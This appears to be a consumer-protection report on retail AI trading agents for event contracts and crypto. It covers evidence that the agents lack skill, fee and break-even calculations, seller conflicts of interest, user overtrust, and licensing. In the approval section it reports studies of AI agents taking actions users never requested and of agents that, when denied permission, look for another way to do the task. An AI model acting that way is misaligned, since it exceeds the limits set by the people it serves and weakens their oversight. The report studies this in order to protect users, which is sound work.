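A seller could use the middle row to advertise that all six models "beat the market", but they did so by holding an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. The same caution hurt them in 2020, when they held 69% in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The trend-following rule did much better that year, though part of its gain came from using a list of companies that are large today.

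Another test replaced the stock in each of the agents' trades with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile of the random ones, where 50 would mean no skill. Removing the headlines or replacing them with another company's did not measurably change the agents' returns either.

These tests could have missed a small amount of skill. With about a year of data, a single run needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck, so the average over all runs is better evidence. The agents also used only public prices and news, had no tools, and made decisions once a week. A seller with its own data or a tested trading signal might do better, and can demonstrate it by publishing the agent's alpha and the share of money it kept in stocks.

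Event contracts offer no market return of this kind. Any profit has to come from other traders, so an agent with no skill should expect to earn zero before costs.

### Who profits on Polymarket

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego, who analysed 222 million trades from Polymarket's public records. Automated traders made $133 million while picking the winning side 49.9% of the time. Retail traders picked it more often, 51.3% of the time, but lost money.

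The groups' results differed because of the prices they paid. The automated accounts bought more than eight days before a contract resolved, on average, while casual retail traders bought about three days before. By then the price had usually moved towards the correct outcome, so a correct bet earned little. Timing accounted for roughly 70% of the automated accounts' advantage. The rest came from better order placement, including earning the spread by posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. No group forecast outcomes better than market prices did, which is a problem for any seller that claims its AI predicts events.

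*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, covers every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025 and uses Della Vedova's definition of a bot. The bots together made $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that made over $100,000 each, and most of the bots lost money. Across all accounts, more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000, almost twice the number that gained as much. One person can own several accounts, so these are not counts of people. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* cites a similar result from a Wall Street Journal analysis, in which 0.1% of Polymarket users took 67% of the profits.

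Della Vedova counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in all, whether or not software ran it. The busiest model in Zhang and colleagues' test made 155 trades on Polymarket in four weeks, so it would almost certainly have counted as a retail trader. If a seller cites the bots' $131 million, its customers' agents may not belong to the group that figure describes.

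Kalshi's election markets show a similar split. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups traders by their number of trades and reports each group's profit after fees as a share of the total amount it traded. People who traded once lost 55.9%, those with 2 to 100 trades lost nearly 10%, and those with 101 to 5,000 trades lost 1.6%. Only traders with more than 5,000 trades made a profit, which was 1.5%. They were 0.2% of users and did 79% of the trading. Paying one cent more for a 50-cent contract is enough to turn their 1.5% profit into a loss.

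### Why professional profits say little about a retail bot

Professional bots often earn money in ways that a retail product cannot copy. One is arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts for less than its guaranteed payout. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found almost $40 million of such profits on Polymarket, including about $2 million in one account. Yang's study of basketball markets found that these gaps close within seconds. An agent that checks prices every 15 minutes will therefore miss nearly all of them.

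Another source of profit is market making, which means continually offering to buy and sell, and earning the spread between the two prices. It takes fast software and a lot of money kept on the exchange. Market makers also profit from other traders' habits. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders buy too much "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". A retail agent with the same habit would lose money to market makers.

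Some products have no trading strategy of their own and instead copy the trades of accounts that have done well. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested this on Polymarket, using simulated orders that accounted for the order book and live trades. Accounts that had profited did not reliably keep profiting, and copying them was not reliably profitable. The copier buys after the original trader has moved the price, and some top-ranked accounts were just lucky.

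Even a real edge can disappear when a seller gives it to many customers. Suppose a contract has a true 45% chance of paying $1, and the order book has 100 contracts for sale at 40 cents, 100 at 43 cents and 100 at 46 cents. One customer whose agent buys 100 contracts pays $40 and makes an average profit of $5. If two more customers' agents then buy 100 each, the second customer makes an average of $2 and the third loses an average of $1. A seller who tested the agent with one account would see only the $5 profit. For the same reason, someone with a profitable strategy that works only with small sums usually gains more by using it than by selling it. A buyer can ask how many customers run the strategy and how much money it can handle.

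Language-model agents may crowd into the same trade without any shared strategy. In Barton and colleagues' memecoin contest, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour on March 1. Of the launch-day buyers who still held it when the researchers checked, 89% were losing money. Those agents all ran the same model, but many retail products also rely on the same few models and the same news.

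Outsiders can rarely check how well the agents on sale perform. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that most crypto projects described as agents do not trade on their own, and that those working through customers' wallets are hard to audit because their activity is spread over many private accounts. Brokers can check more easily because they hold the records of every linked agent. The payments they receive for agents' orders also give an indirect measure of performance. The Information explains that trading firms pay brokers according to what they expect to earn from filling an order. If agents consistently traded ahead of price moves, those firms would earn less from their orders and would probably pay less for them. An official could ask a broker for both the trading records and the payment figures.

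### Results that favour the agents

Some agents have made money. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices for six weeks from April. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. The announcement does not make clear whether the money was real, and it lists Qwen as the most profitable model in one place and Kimi in another.

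One model's results look even better in a longer test. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a simulation in which a Tsinghua University team disguised Chinese stocks so that models could not recognise them. From the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the market index gained 36.9%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* notes that the Tsinghua team traced most of the agents' returns to the market and to investment styles, so Qwen's gain was not all due to stock-picking skill.

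Buyers can predict little about what an agent will earn from the name of its model. Qwen models also won Alpha Arena, but they ran nearly all of the futures agents that trailed retail traders, and the memecoin agents whose median account lost half its deposit. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena and last in Hong Kong. These results do not contradict each other, because the model versions, markets and instructions differed.

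The strongest argument for the sellers is that models are improving quickly and newer ones have replaced all six from the Kalshi test. Zhang and colleagues tested four successors, but only for three days and with simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Either result could be luck over so short a time.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (November 2026) covers more recent models. Its agents built prediction models from disguised financial data and decided how much of a balance to stake on them. Average returns were 20.2% for agents running Claude Opus 5.5, 11.1% for Kimi K3, and only 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because half of the Sol agents never staked anything. None of the agents beat the platform's own benchmark. Opus agents given identical instructions usually ended more than 10 percentage points apart, so even with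 the best of these models, a customer's result would depend heavily on chance.

The choice of model clearly mattered in that test, but it made no measurable difference in another. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded crypto-trading situations with three recent models. Their decisions were about equally good, although Claude Fable 5 cost roughly 25 times as much to run as the cheapest model. A better model may help more with building a statistical forecast than with guessing where a coin's price will go in the next few hours. A seller who claims a newer model trades better should therefore have live results from that model, in the same market and on the same kind of task as the product.

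## Counting the full cost of using the agent

A buyer can work out most of what an agent will cost, but can rarely know what it will earn. The seller's pricing page may list only the subscription, while exchanges, brokers, AI companies and payment firms charge the customer separately. With event contracts, a higher total cost also means the agent's predictions have to be more accurate for the customer to break even.

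### Trading fees

Kalshi charges a fee to the taker, the trader who accepts an offer already in the order book:

fee per contract = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)

Under this formula, Kalshi's fee peaks at 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract and falls to 0.63 cents for a 90-cent contract. InGame (2026), which compares fees across US event-contract platforms, verified the formula on September 1. 0xinsider's *Kalshi fees explained* matches these amounts to Kalshi's schedule of February 5, 2026. Customers can see the fee before they buy, but only by clicking an "i" icon on the order screen, according to Kalshi's *Fees*.

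The maker, who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it, pays a quarter of the taker fee in some markets and nothing in others. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that makers now pay half the taker rate on most parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. An agent's choice of order type can therefore matter more than the choice of exchange. River Markets' *Kalshi fees* describes a test order for 50,000 Kalshi contracts in which taking the available offers cost $598 in fees and posting offers cost $155. River Markets has an interest in the comparison because it routes orders for traders.

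Splitting a trade into small orders can raise its fees because of rounding. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* states that the exchange rounds balances to the whole cent for customers who are not its direct members, and refunds the excess only within a single order. Under that rule, buying 100 contracts at 10 cents each incurs 63 cents in fees as one order, but $1 as 100 separate orders.

Polymarket uses the same formula, with rates that vary by category. The rate is 0.05 for elections, sports and finance, 0.01 for economics, weather and most crypto markets, and zero for geopolitics. On a 50-cent contract, the fees are 1.25 cents, 0.25 cents and zero, respectively. Makers pay no fee. US customers trade on a separate Polymarket exchange, where InGame lists a rate of 0.05 for every category.

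These rates can change quickly. Until November 20, Polymarket charged 0.05 for economics and 0.04 for elections. The economics rate has since fallen by 80%, and the elections rate has risen by 25%. A seller's cost estimate should give the date of the fee schedule it is based on.

A broker may add its own charge. Sleeper's *Fee Disclosure* (2025) lists separate fees of 1 cent per contract for the broker and 1 cent for Kalshi. InGame gives the same split for Robinhood. On a 5-cent contract, a flat 2-cent fee is 40% of the price, while Kalshi's own formula would charge about a third of a cent.

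### Spread, slippage and delay

If the best offer to buy a contract is 49 cents and the best offer to sell is 51, the spread is 2 cents and a buyer pays 1 cent above the midpoint. InGame puts typical spreads at 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones. With a 10-cent spread, the buyer pays 5 cents above the midpoint, almost three times Kalshi's highest standard fee.

No fee schedule lists the spread, but anyone can read it from the order book. Slippage is harder to know in advance, and the customer needs a log of expected and actual prices to measure it. Some quotes already include the spread and fees, as the crypto exchange Kraken's do for trades placed through Telegram chat, according to its *Fee Schedule*, so a customer would have to compare the quote with the order book at the same moment to find the cost.

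Small trading costs add up when an agent trades often. Nguyen and Pham estimate that costs of 0.1% to 0.2% for each purchase and sale can cut the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. They add that two rounds of debate between language models can cost another 0.05% to 0.2% because the price moves during the debate. HedgeAgents, one of the systems they reviewed, had a reported three-year return of 405% before any trading costs.

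### Subscriptions, profit shares and other charges

A subscription costs the same whether the agent trades or not. A profit share can cost customers money even when their trades make nothing overall, though it looks fairer than a subscription. Suppose a seller takes 20% of each month's profit, and an account gains $200 in January and loses $200 in February. The trades broke even, but the customer has paid $40. If the account gains $200 again in March, the seller takes another $40 unless the contract has a high-water mark, a rule that the seller earns nothing until the account passes its previous peak.

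Running the language model also costs money. Nguyen and Pham estimate $0.50 to $2.00 per decision for a system of seven agents, which comes to $15 to $60 a month with one decision a day, or $720 to $2,880 with one every 30 minutes. A single model costs less, but prices vary widely between models. With a linked agent, these charges appear on the AI company's bill, so the broker and the bot seller may never see them.

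Moving money can cost more than trading. According to Kalshi's *Debit card deposits*, a debit card deposit may carry a 2% processing fee, which is $20 on $1,000. Bank transfers are free. Polymarket charges nothing for deposits or withdrawals, but InGame reports that the companies that convert dollars into crypto for its users may take 1% to 4.5%. An agent with its own crypto wallet also pays a network fee for each blockchain transaction, whether or not the trade makes money.

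Sellers can easily leave out the cost of keeping tax records. In both the United States and the United Kingdom, swapping one cryptocurrency for another counts as a sale for tax purposes, so an agent that does this ten times a day creates over 3,600 taxable events a year. The customer then needs tax software, an accountant or the time to work through the records by hand. American investors who do not trade as a business generally cannot deduct the agent's subscription fee, so they may owe tax on their gains even if the fee was as large as the gains.

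### Extra costs of perpetual futures

Exchanges charge fees on the full value of a perpetual futures position, not just on the customer's deposit. Kalshi's taker fee ranges from 0.026% to 0.12% depending on how much the customer trades, according to Sandmark's *Kalshi's Monetization of Crypto Perpetual Futures Starts This Week* (2026). At the top rate, a customer who deposits $1,000 and takes a $5,000 position pays $12 to open and close it, or 1.2% of the deposit. Kraken charges 0.25% each way on one of its simpler products for betting on prices, which would come to $25 on a position of the same size.

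Customers may also owe funding payments. Kalshi's *How Funding Works* explains that when the contract trades above the coin's price, customers betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall, and the reverse applies when it trades below. Kalshi calculates the payment every eight hours. It caps each payment at 2% and sets rates below 0.01% to zero, according to its *What are perpetual futures*. On the $5,000 position, a steady rate of 0.01% would cost $45 over a 30-day month, while a single payment at the cap would take $100, a tenth of the deposit. There may be another charge if the exchange closes the position because the deposit is running out. Robinhood's *Perpetual futures fees* lists one of 0.05% of the amount closed, or $2.50 here, which goes to the partner exchange.

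### The break-even rule

For an event contract held to settlement, these costs combine into one rule. Let q be the true probability that the contract pays $1, p the purchase price in dollars, f the fee per contract, F the fixed costs per month and n the number of contracts bought per month. Then:

average profit per contract = q − p − f − F/n

The agent makes money on average only if q is greater than p + f + F/n.

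Suppose a customer pays $69 a month for an agent that buys 1,000 contracts on Kalshi that month, at 51 cents each when the midpoint is 50 cents. The fee per contract is 0.07 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 1.75 cents, and the subscription adds 6.9 cents. The break-even probability is 51 + 1.75 + 6.9, or 59.65%. Without the subscription, it would be 52.75%.

The midpoint implies a chance of about 50%, so the agent has to find contracts that the market underprices by almost 10 percentage points on average. That is hard to do, given that no group of Polymarket traders in Della Vedova's analysis forecast better than market prices.

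Offering to buy at 49 cents instead would lower the break-even probability, before counting the subscription, to about 49.4%, even with a maker fee. But the offer may never be filled, and traders with fresher news are most likely to accept it when the contract has become worth less than 49 cents, so the contracts the agent gets this way will tend to be worse than average.

An investor who sells before settlement pays a second fee and gets the lower price in the spread. If the agent buys at 51 cents when the best buyer is offering 49, it needs a buyer at about 54.5 cents to recover its trading costs.

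### Account size and trading frequency

For a customer with $1,000, a $69 monthly subscription is 6.9% of the account each month, or $828 over a year. The same monthly fee is 27.6% of a $250 account, 5.5% of a $1,250 account (roughly the average in Robinhood's agent accounts), and 0.69% of a $10,000 account.

Buying more contracts spreads the subscription more thinly. The next table keeps the purchase price at 51 cents.

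| Contracts per month | Subscription per contract | Break-even probability | Total purchase cost, with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34.5 cents | 87.25% | $105.50 |
| 500 | 13.8 cents | 66.55% | $263.75 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 cents | 59.65% | $527.50 |
| 5,000 | 1.38 cents | 54.13% | $2,637.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.35 cents | 53.10% | $10,550.00 |

A customer with $1,000 could buy 5,000 contracts in a month only by reusing the money as earlier contracts settle. Larger orders would also get worse prices, which the table does not include.

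Trading more helps only if the agent's forecasts are right more than 52.75% of the time. An agent that is right 55% of the time earns 2.25 cents per contract before the subscription fee, so it needs about 3,070 contracts a month to cover the $69 fee. If it is right 52% of the time, it loses 0.75 cents per contract. Including the fee, the customer loses $76.50 a month with 1,000 contracts and $144 with 10,000. A seller who advises customers to trade more to "get value" from the subscription may be increasing their losses.

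### How sellers' pay can conflict with users' interests

A charge per trade, such as Sleeper's $10 for every 1,000 contracts, gives a broker little financial reason to slow down an overactive agent, though the charge is not improper in itself.

Referral payments can influence which product a customer hears about. *Kraken Review 2026* (Allen, 2026) discloses that the website may receive compensation from some of the brokers on the page, and states that this does not affect its ratings. A bot seller with a similar arrangement might send customers to the exchange that pays it the most. For 1,000 election contracts at 50 cents, the choice between Polymarket's fee and a broker's flat 2 cents changes the customer's cost by $7.50.

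Exchanges also reward customers directly. *Kalshi Files a Deposit and Trading Rewards Programme Worth Up to $5,000* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a two-year scheme that lets Kalshi match deposits and trading with bonus credits. Kalshi can target customers by account age, location and inactivity, so an offer could reach someone who has just switched off a losing agent.

Under Polymarket's *Maker rebates*, makers receive a percentage that depends on their trading volume over the past 30 days. A company that sells an agent and keeps such rebates could profit from pointless trades. For example, an agent that buys 1,000 contracts at 51 cents and immediately sells them at 49 cents loses $20 on the spread and about $35 in Kalshi fees. If the company received 0.2 cents for each contract bought or sold, it would earn $4 while the customer lost $55.

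Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives* reports that CFTC staff have noticed exchanges submitting deficient filings about incentive programmes more often. Kalshi moved to end its Volume Incentive Program in October without giving a reason, according to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026). At the time, regulators were examining more than $5 billion of repeated trades in its Ether perpetual futures.

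Kalshi (2026) denied that these were wash trades, which create a false appearance of activity. It said it pays market makers a flat fee for keeping offers available, so they have no reason to inflate volume. It also refunds all perpetual futures trading fees to members that clear their own trades, usually professional firms. A retail customer's agent may therefore pay 0.12% to trade against a firm that pays nothing. None of these reports concerns an agent sold to retail users, but they show how much the rewards can differ between the two sides of a trade.

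The sharpest conflict of interest arises when a company trades against its own customers. In its *Emergency Rule Certification* (2021), the exchange Kalshi described barriers to keep other members' confidential information from its trading affiliate, and promised to tell members about conflicts. An affiliate can help customers by offering to trade when nobody else will, but its profits may come from those same customers.

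An agent's seller could profit at its customers' expense because it may know what their agents are about to buy. It could buy contracts at 40 cents, let the agents push the price up, and sell to them at 43. A buyer should ask whether the seller, its staff or its affiliates trade in the same markets, and whether they can see customers' orders in advance. The seller's legal duty to answer depends on its regulatory status, but a buyer can learn something from a refusal either way.

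### A one-page cost statement

A seller should be able to fill in a statement like this one before the customer pays. The example uses the $1,000 account from above, funded by bank transfer, with 1,000 contracts bought directly on Kalshi and held to settlement. It assumes the subscription covers the cost of the language model.

| Cost | Example month | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $69.00 | Seller's pricing page |
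| Profit share | $0 | Seller's contract, including any high-water mark |
| Model usage and data | $0 | Seller's terms or the AI company's bill |
| Exchange fees | $17.50 | Exchange's dated schedule and the trade log |
| Broker fees | $0 | Broker's fee disclosure |
| Spread, measured from the midpoint | $10.00 | Order book when the agent traded |
| Slippage | $0 if all orders fill at 51 cents | Expected and actual prices in the trade log |
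| Funding and forced-closure charges | $0 | Exchange's rules and account history |
| Blockchain fees | $0 | Wallet's transaction history |
| Deposits and withdrawals | $0 | Payment screen and the exchange's help pages |
| Tax records | The customer's time | Sample export from the seller or exchange |
| **Total** | **$96.50, or 9.65% of the account** | |

Below the table, the seller should state:

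- The break-even probability at the agent's typical purchase price, which is 59.65% here.
- The same total for a smaller account and for a month with half as many trades.
- Every company that earns money from the customer's trades or deposits, and how much the seller receives from each.
- Whether the seller or anyone connected to it trades in the same markets.
- How much notice the customer will get before a price changes, and what it costs to cancel.

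## Checking whether users trust the agent too much

A user trusts an agent too much when they rely on it more than its reliability justifies. This can happen even when the user approves every trade, for example if they put in $20,000 because the agent sounds like an expert. Delegating decisions is not in itself a sign of too much trust. Letting an agent trade $200 unchecked may be reasonable if the user can switch it off and knows that most such agents have lost money.

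A survey of how much users trust the agent will not tell these two people apart. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) covers 392 trials in which people rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to reject its help, check its work or delegate fully. In 79% of the trials with high trust ratings, they still rejected the help or checked the work. A reviewer learns more by watching what users do and finding out whether they know what they are risking.

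### How closely people follow AI advice

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, tested whether people follow investment advice more or less closely when it comes from AI. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing Use Cases and Experimental Research* (2024) describes the experiment, in which 7,771 Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed income and cash. Most first received a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. The source made no statistically significant difference to how closely they followed the suggestion.

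Some of the suggestions were deliberately bad. People followed these less closely but still moved towards them. Cautious investors who received no advice put 35% of the money into shares. Those told to put in 75%, which was plainly wrong for them, chose 45% on average, about a quarter of the way from 35% to the advised figure.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, ran a similar test with 400 South Korean workers who manage their own workplace pensions. Participants chose a portfolio from 11 products, then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their choice. One AI portfolio was much riskier than the other. Four in five participants revised their choice, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The group that saw the riskier portfolio took more risk, with no measurable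 difference in its Sharpe ratio.

The recommendations were partly random. The researchers asked each of two 2024 models the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for one model and 16 times for the other. Two customers who ask the same question a minute apart may therefore get recommendations with different levels of risk.

### When people trust AI too little

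The Korean participants also overrated their own judgement. After the task, 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only about 3% were right.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found too little trust among 130 customers of a German savings bank, who decided whether to invest in ten personal loans. When the advice was identical, customers followed it 68% of the time if it came from AI alone and 79% of the time if a banker had also been involved. Following the advice more closely earned them more money. A second experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them think it was better. The seller of a trading agent could get the same effect by adding a named "expert" who changes nothing, so a reviewer should ask what that person does.

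Earlier research has found both "algorithm aversion", where people avoid an algorithm that outperforms humans, and the opposite. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that aversion weakens when people keep some control over the final decision. They also cite a study in which automated portfolio advice improved diversification, most of all for investors who had been poorly diversified. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) gives another reason not to treat distrust as the safe option. A customer who trusts a model too much to pick event contracts may still give too little weight to its scam warnings.

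### How trust grows with use

A language model can justify a bad trade as fluently as a good one. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented facts in the stock recommendations of four AI products. Evidence is mixed on whether explanations make people follow advice more closely. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which people adjusted their decisions too far towards AI predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations. In the Korean experiment, the share of the advice that carried through was 41% with a short rationale and 32% without one, but the difference could have been chance.

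Early wins can mislead users even if the agent does nothing to persuade them. An agent with no skill that buys 50-cent contracts will get at least 7 of its first 10 right about 17% of the time. If 1,000 people start using it, roughly 170 will see a result that looks like skill, and those users have the most reason to deposit more.

*Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) found that people in an experimental asset market took more risk when they could see how well others had done, and still more when they could copy those traders directly. In an experiment commissioned by France's financial regulator, participants who could copy whoever had performed best over the previous four rounds also moved money into the riskier asset. An agent that shows a leaderboard of other users' agents with a "copy" button combines the two features that increased risk-taking in the first experiment.

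Once a system seems to work, people also check it less. Yang and colleagues cite a study of recruiters who assessed CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI and stopped paying attention. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a survey in which office workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But experience does not always reduce oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, suggesting that experienced users more often let an agent's actions be approved automatically but also interrupt it more often.

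The design of an app also affects how much people trade. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FCA, tested four features of trading apps on more than 9,000 people. Frequent pop-up notifications about price moves raised the number of trades by 11%. Points towards a prize draw raised it by 12%, even though the draw was worth only 0.1p per person on average. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of traders had no significant effect overall, but they increased trading more among people with low financial literacy. None of the features made the final portfolios significantly riskier.

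The FCA's *Playing the market* looked at real trading records. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, people using apps with more features like push notifications and prize draws traded more and often earned less. These users were also younger and had lower incomes, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether warnings and delays help

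Warnings work better when users see them as they decide. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI and Retail Investing Scams and Countermeasures* (2024), 2,010 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments, three of them scams, on a simulated social media feed. Scams improved with AI tools, including one for an AI trading algorithm, attracted 22% more money than ordinary versions.

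The researchers then tested two kinds of warning against the improved scams. Showing people an example of a scam and a list of warning signs beforehand cut the amount they invested in scams by 10%. Labeling the suspicious posts cut it by 31%. Even with the labels, people put nearly 40% of their money into scams, although the experiment's rules required them to invest all of it somewhere.

People invested about as much in posts labeled "high risk" in red as in posts labeled "medium risk" in yellow. This rough comparison suggests that users notice the presence of a warning more than its content. An agent that puts the same warning on every trade therefore gives them little help in spotting the dangerous ones.

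Warnings also wear off. The same report cites an American study in which educational videos cut people's willingness to invest in frauds by 44%, an effect that faded over six months but was stronger with a reminder. A seller should therefore repeat the main warning when a customer adds money or raises a limit. (Some warnings are also legal requirements.)

A warning can still help after losses begin. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Western Australia monitored money transfers and wrote to people who seemed to be paying scammers. Of those who received a letter, 73% stopped sending money and 13% sent less. Some would have stopped anyway, but a broker could send a similar message to customers whose agents keep losing money.

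The evidence above bears only indirectly on three other remedies:

- **Published loss rates.** "63% of agents have not made money", which follows from the figure Polystrat's team gave CoinDesk, is easy to understand. Customers may still assume that they will be among the other 37%, much as the Korean participants overrated their own portfolios. The scam experiment suggests putting the figure on the deposit screen.
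- **Delays.** A 24-hour wait before a first deposit or a higher limit takes effect gives a customer time to reconsider. A delay before each trade would be a poor substitute, because prices move while the agent waits.
- **Comprehension questions.** A quiz can show that a customer does not understand a product, but a pass is weak evidence that they will judge it well. The Korean participants answered three questions about risk and return before they chose, and many still misjudged their own portfolios. If the app lets people retry until they pass, the result means even less.

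A large broker could test all three on its own customers. For example, it could show a random half of new users a loss rate, then compare the two halves' deposits and losses a few months later. An official could ask for the results.

### Whether approving each trade helps

Many sellers present user approval of each trade as the main safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this kind of safeguard on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the actions that went too far. About a third of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

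A second group set rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting files or "ask" for spending money. They did worse, letting through about 60% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, so a customer's sense of control is not evidence that the safeguard works.

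Some approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an extra phone call to the airport. The test also took only about 11 minutes and involved no real money. Approval could become more of a habit over months of use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving agents with access to users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do.

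A prompt that reads "Buy 500 YES at 0.51?" has the same fault. A better one would give the total cost ($255 before fees), the most the user can lose, the share of the account at stake and the chance of winning needed to break even. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. It also notes that an agent denied permission will look for another way to do the task. A user who rejects one trade may therefore soon see a similar one, and should be able to reject the whole idea behind the trade.

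Fewer prompts may also be safer, because a request to approve a trade is a notification about the market, and notifications increased trading in the FCA's experiment. A seller could reserve prompts for unusual or large trades and use fixed limits for the rest.

### Testing the product with real users

The test needs participants who resemble the product's customers but have never used the product. They should sign up in the normal way and use the agent for at least a week, with simulated money or small sums, because people may watch it closely on the first day and much less by the seventh. The reviewer then asks them four questions, which they answer without consulting the help pages. The answers below are for an agent that can trade without approval in a $1,000 brokerage account, using no borrowed money.

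| Question | Correct answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do without asking you? | Buy and sell anything the account allows, including what I already hold there | "It only suggests trades" |
| What is the most you could lose? | All $1,000, plus any subscription | "About 10%", because losses so far have been small |
| Who pays if the agent makes a mistake? | I do, unless the contract says otherwise | "The broker" or "the AI company" |
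| How do you stop it, and what happens to what it has bought? | Switch off its access at the broker; I keep the positions and they can still lose money | "Close the chat" |

The question about losses is worth including because Gathergood and colleagues cite a survey in which almost half of new investors without an adviser did not know that losing money was a risk. A fifth question measures excess trust directly: "Out of 100 customers, how many make money?" If the true figure is 37 and the average guess is 70, users think the product is far better than it is.

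Next, the reviewer asks each person to stop the agent while it has one open position and one order waiting. To pass, they must end the agent's access and cancel the waiting order within two minutes and without help, then name the position they still hold. The reviewer should check the account records to confirm each result. A person fails if they delete the AI app from their phone and say the agent has stopped while the broker still lists it as connected.

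If the product relies on users to approve trades, the reviewer can also plant errors in a simulated account. Out of 20 proposed trades, 5 might break the user's instructions, for example by exceeding a spending limit. The reviewer counts how many of these 5 the user approves and how many of the other 15 they reject, since a user who rejects everything is not supervising well either. The reviewer should tell users about the planted trades afterwards.

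No pass mark can be exact, but the loss question and the stopping task should have the strictest one because a customer who fails either can lose the whole account. It is reasonable to require that 95% of users pass each. Ten people are enough to reject a bad product, because if the true failure rate were 5%, two or more of them would fail the same task only about 9% of the time.

Approving a product requires testing more people. If 27 out of 30 pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, so a reviewer should test 60 and require at least 57 to pass both the loss question and the stopping task. For the other three questions in the table, 54 out of 60 is enough. If users approve more than one in ten of the planted errors, the seller should not describe approval as a safeguard. A seller whose product fails should change the screens or the controls, rather than just add a paragraph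 to the terms of service, and then repeat the test with new people.

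## Working out who needs a licence and who is responsible

A product can pass every test so far and still be illegal to sell. The same bot may need a licence to trade event contracts but not to buy bitcoin, and may be off limits to retail users in London. Regulators look at what the product does and how the seller makes money. Reviewers should do the same rather than rely on the disclaimers sellers often use, such as "for educational purposes only" or "not financial advice".

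### Six questions to ask in order

1. What does the agent trade? In the United States, the seller of an agent that trades both stocks and event contracts may have to register with both the SEC and the CFTC. Unleveraged crypto has the least federal protection.
2. Who decides on each trade? A seller that only sends messages usually has lighter duties than one whose software places the orders.
3. Does the output depend on the customer? Sending every subscriber the same signal is close to publishing, while adjusting it to a user's balance or positions is close to personal advice.
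4. Who earns money, and from what? Most licensing rules apply only to people who do this for pay. A flat subscription fits an adviser or publisher, and a cut of each trade is a sign of a broker.
5. Who holds the money? A bot seller that takes deposits needs far more permissions than one that sends messages.
6. Where is the customer? A seller in Texas with a customer in Leeds has UK rules to follow. Within the United States, the customer's state matters for event contracts.

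The reviewer can then look the company up. The National Futures Association's BASIC database lists firms registered with the CFTC, the SEC's adviser search covers advisers, and BrokerCheck covers brokers. The UK's FCA has its own register. The entry should match the company named in the customer's contract, because different companies in a large group may hold different licences. Robinhood, for example, has a registered broker-dealer for stocks, a CFTC-registered firm for futures and swaps, an SEC-registered adviser, and a company with state crypto licences. It offers its agent accounts as self-directed brokerage accounts, not through the adviser.

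### When an American seller has to register

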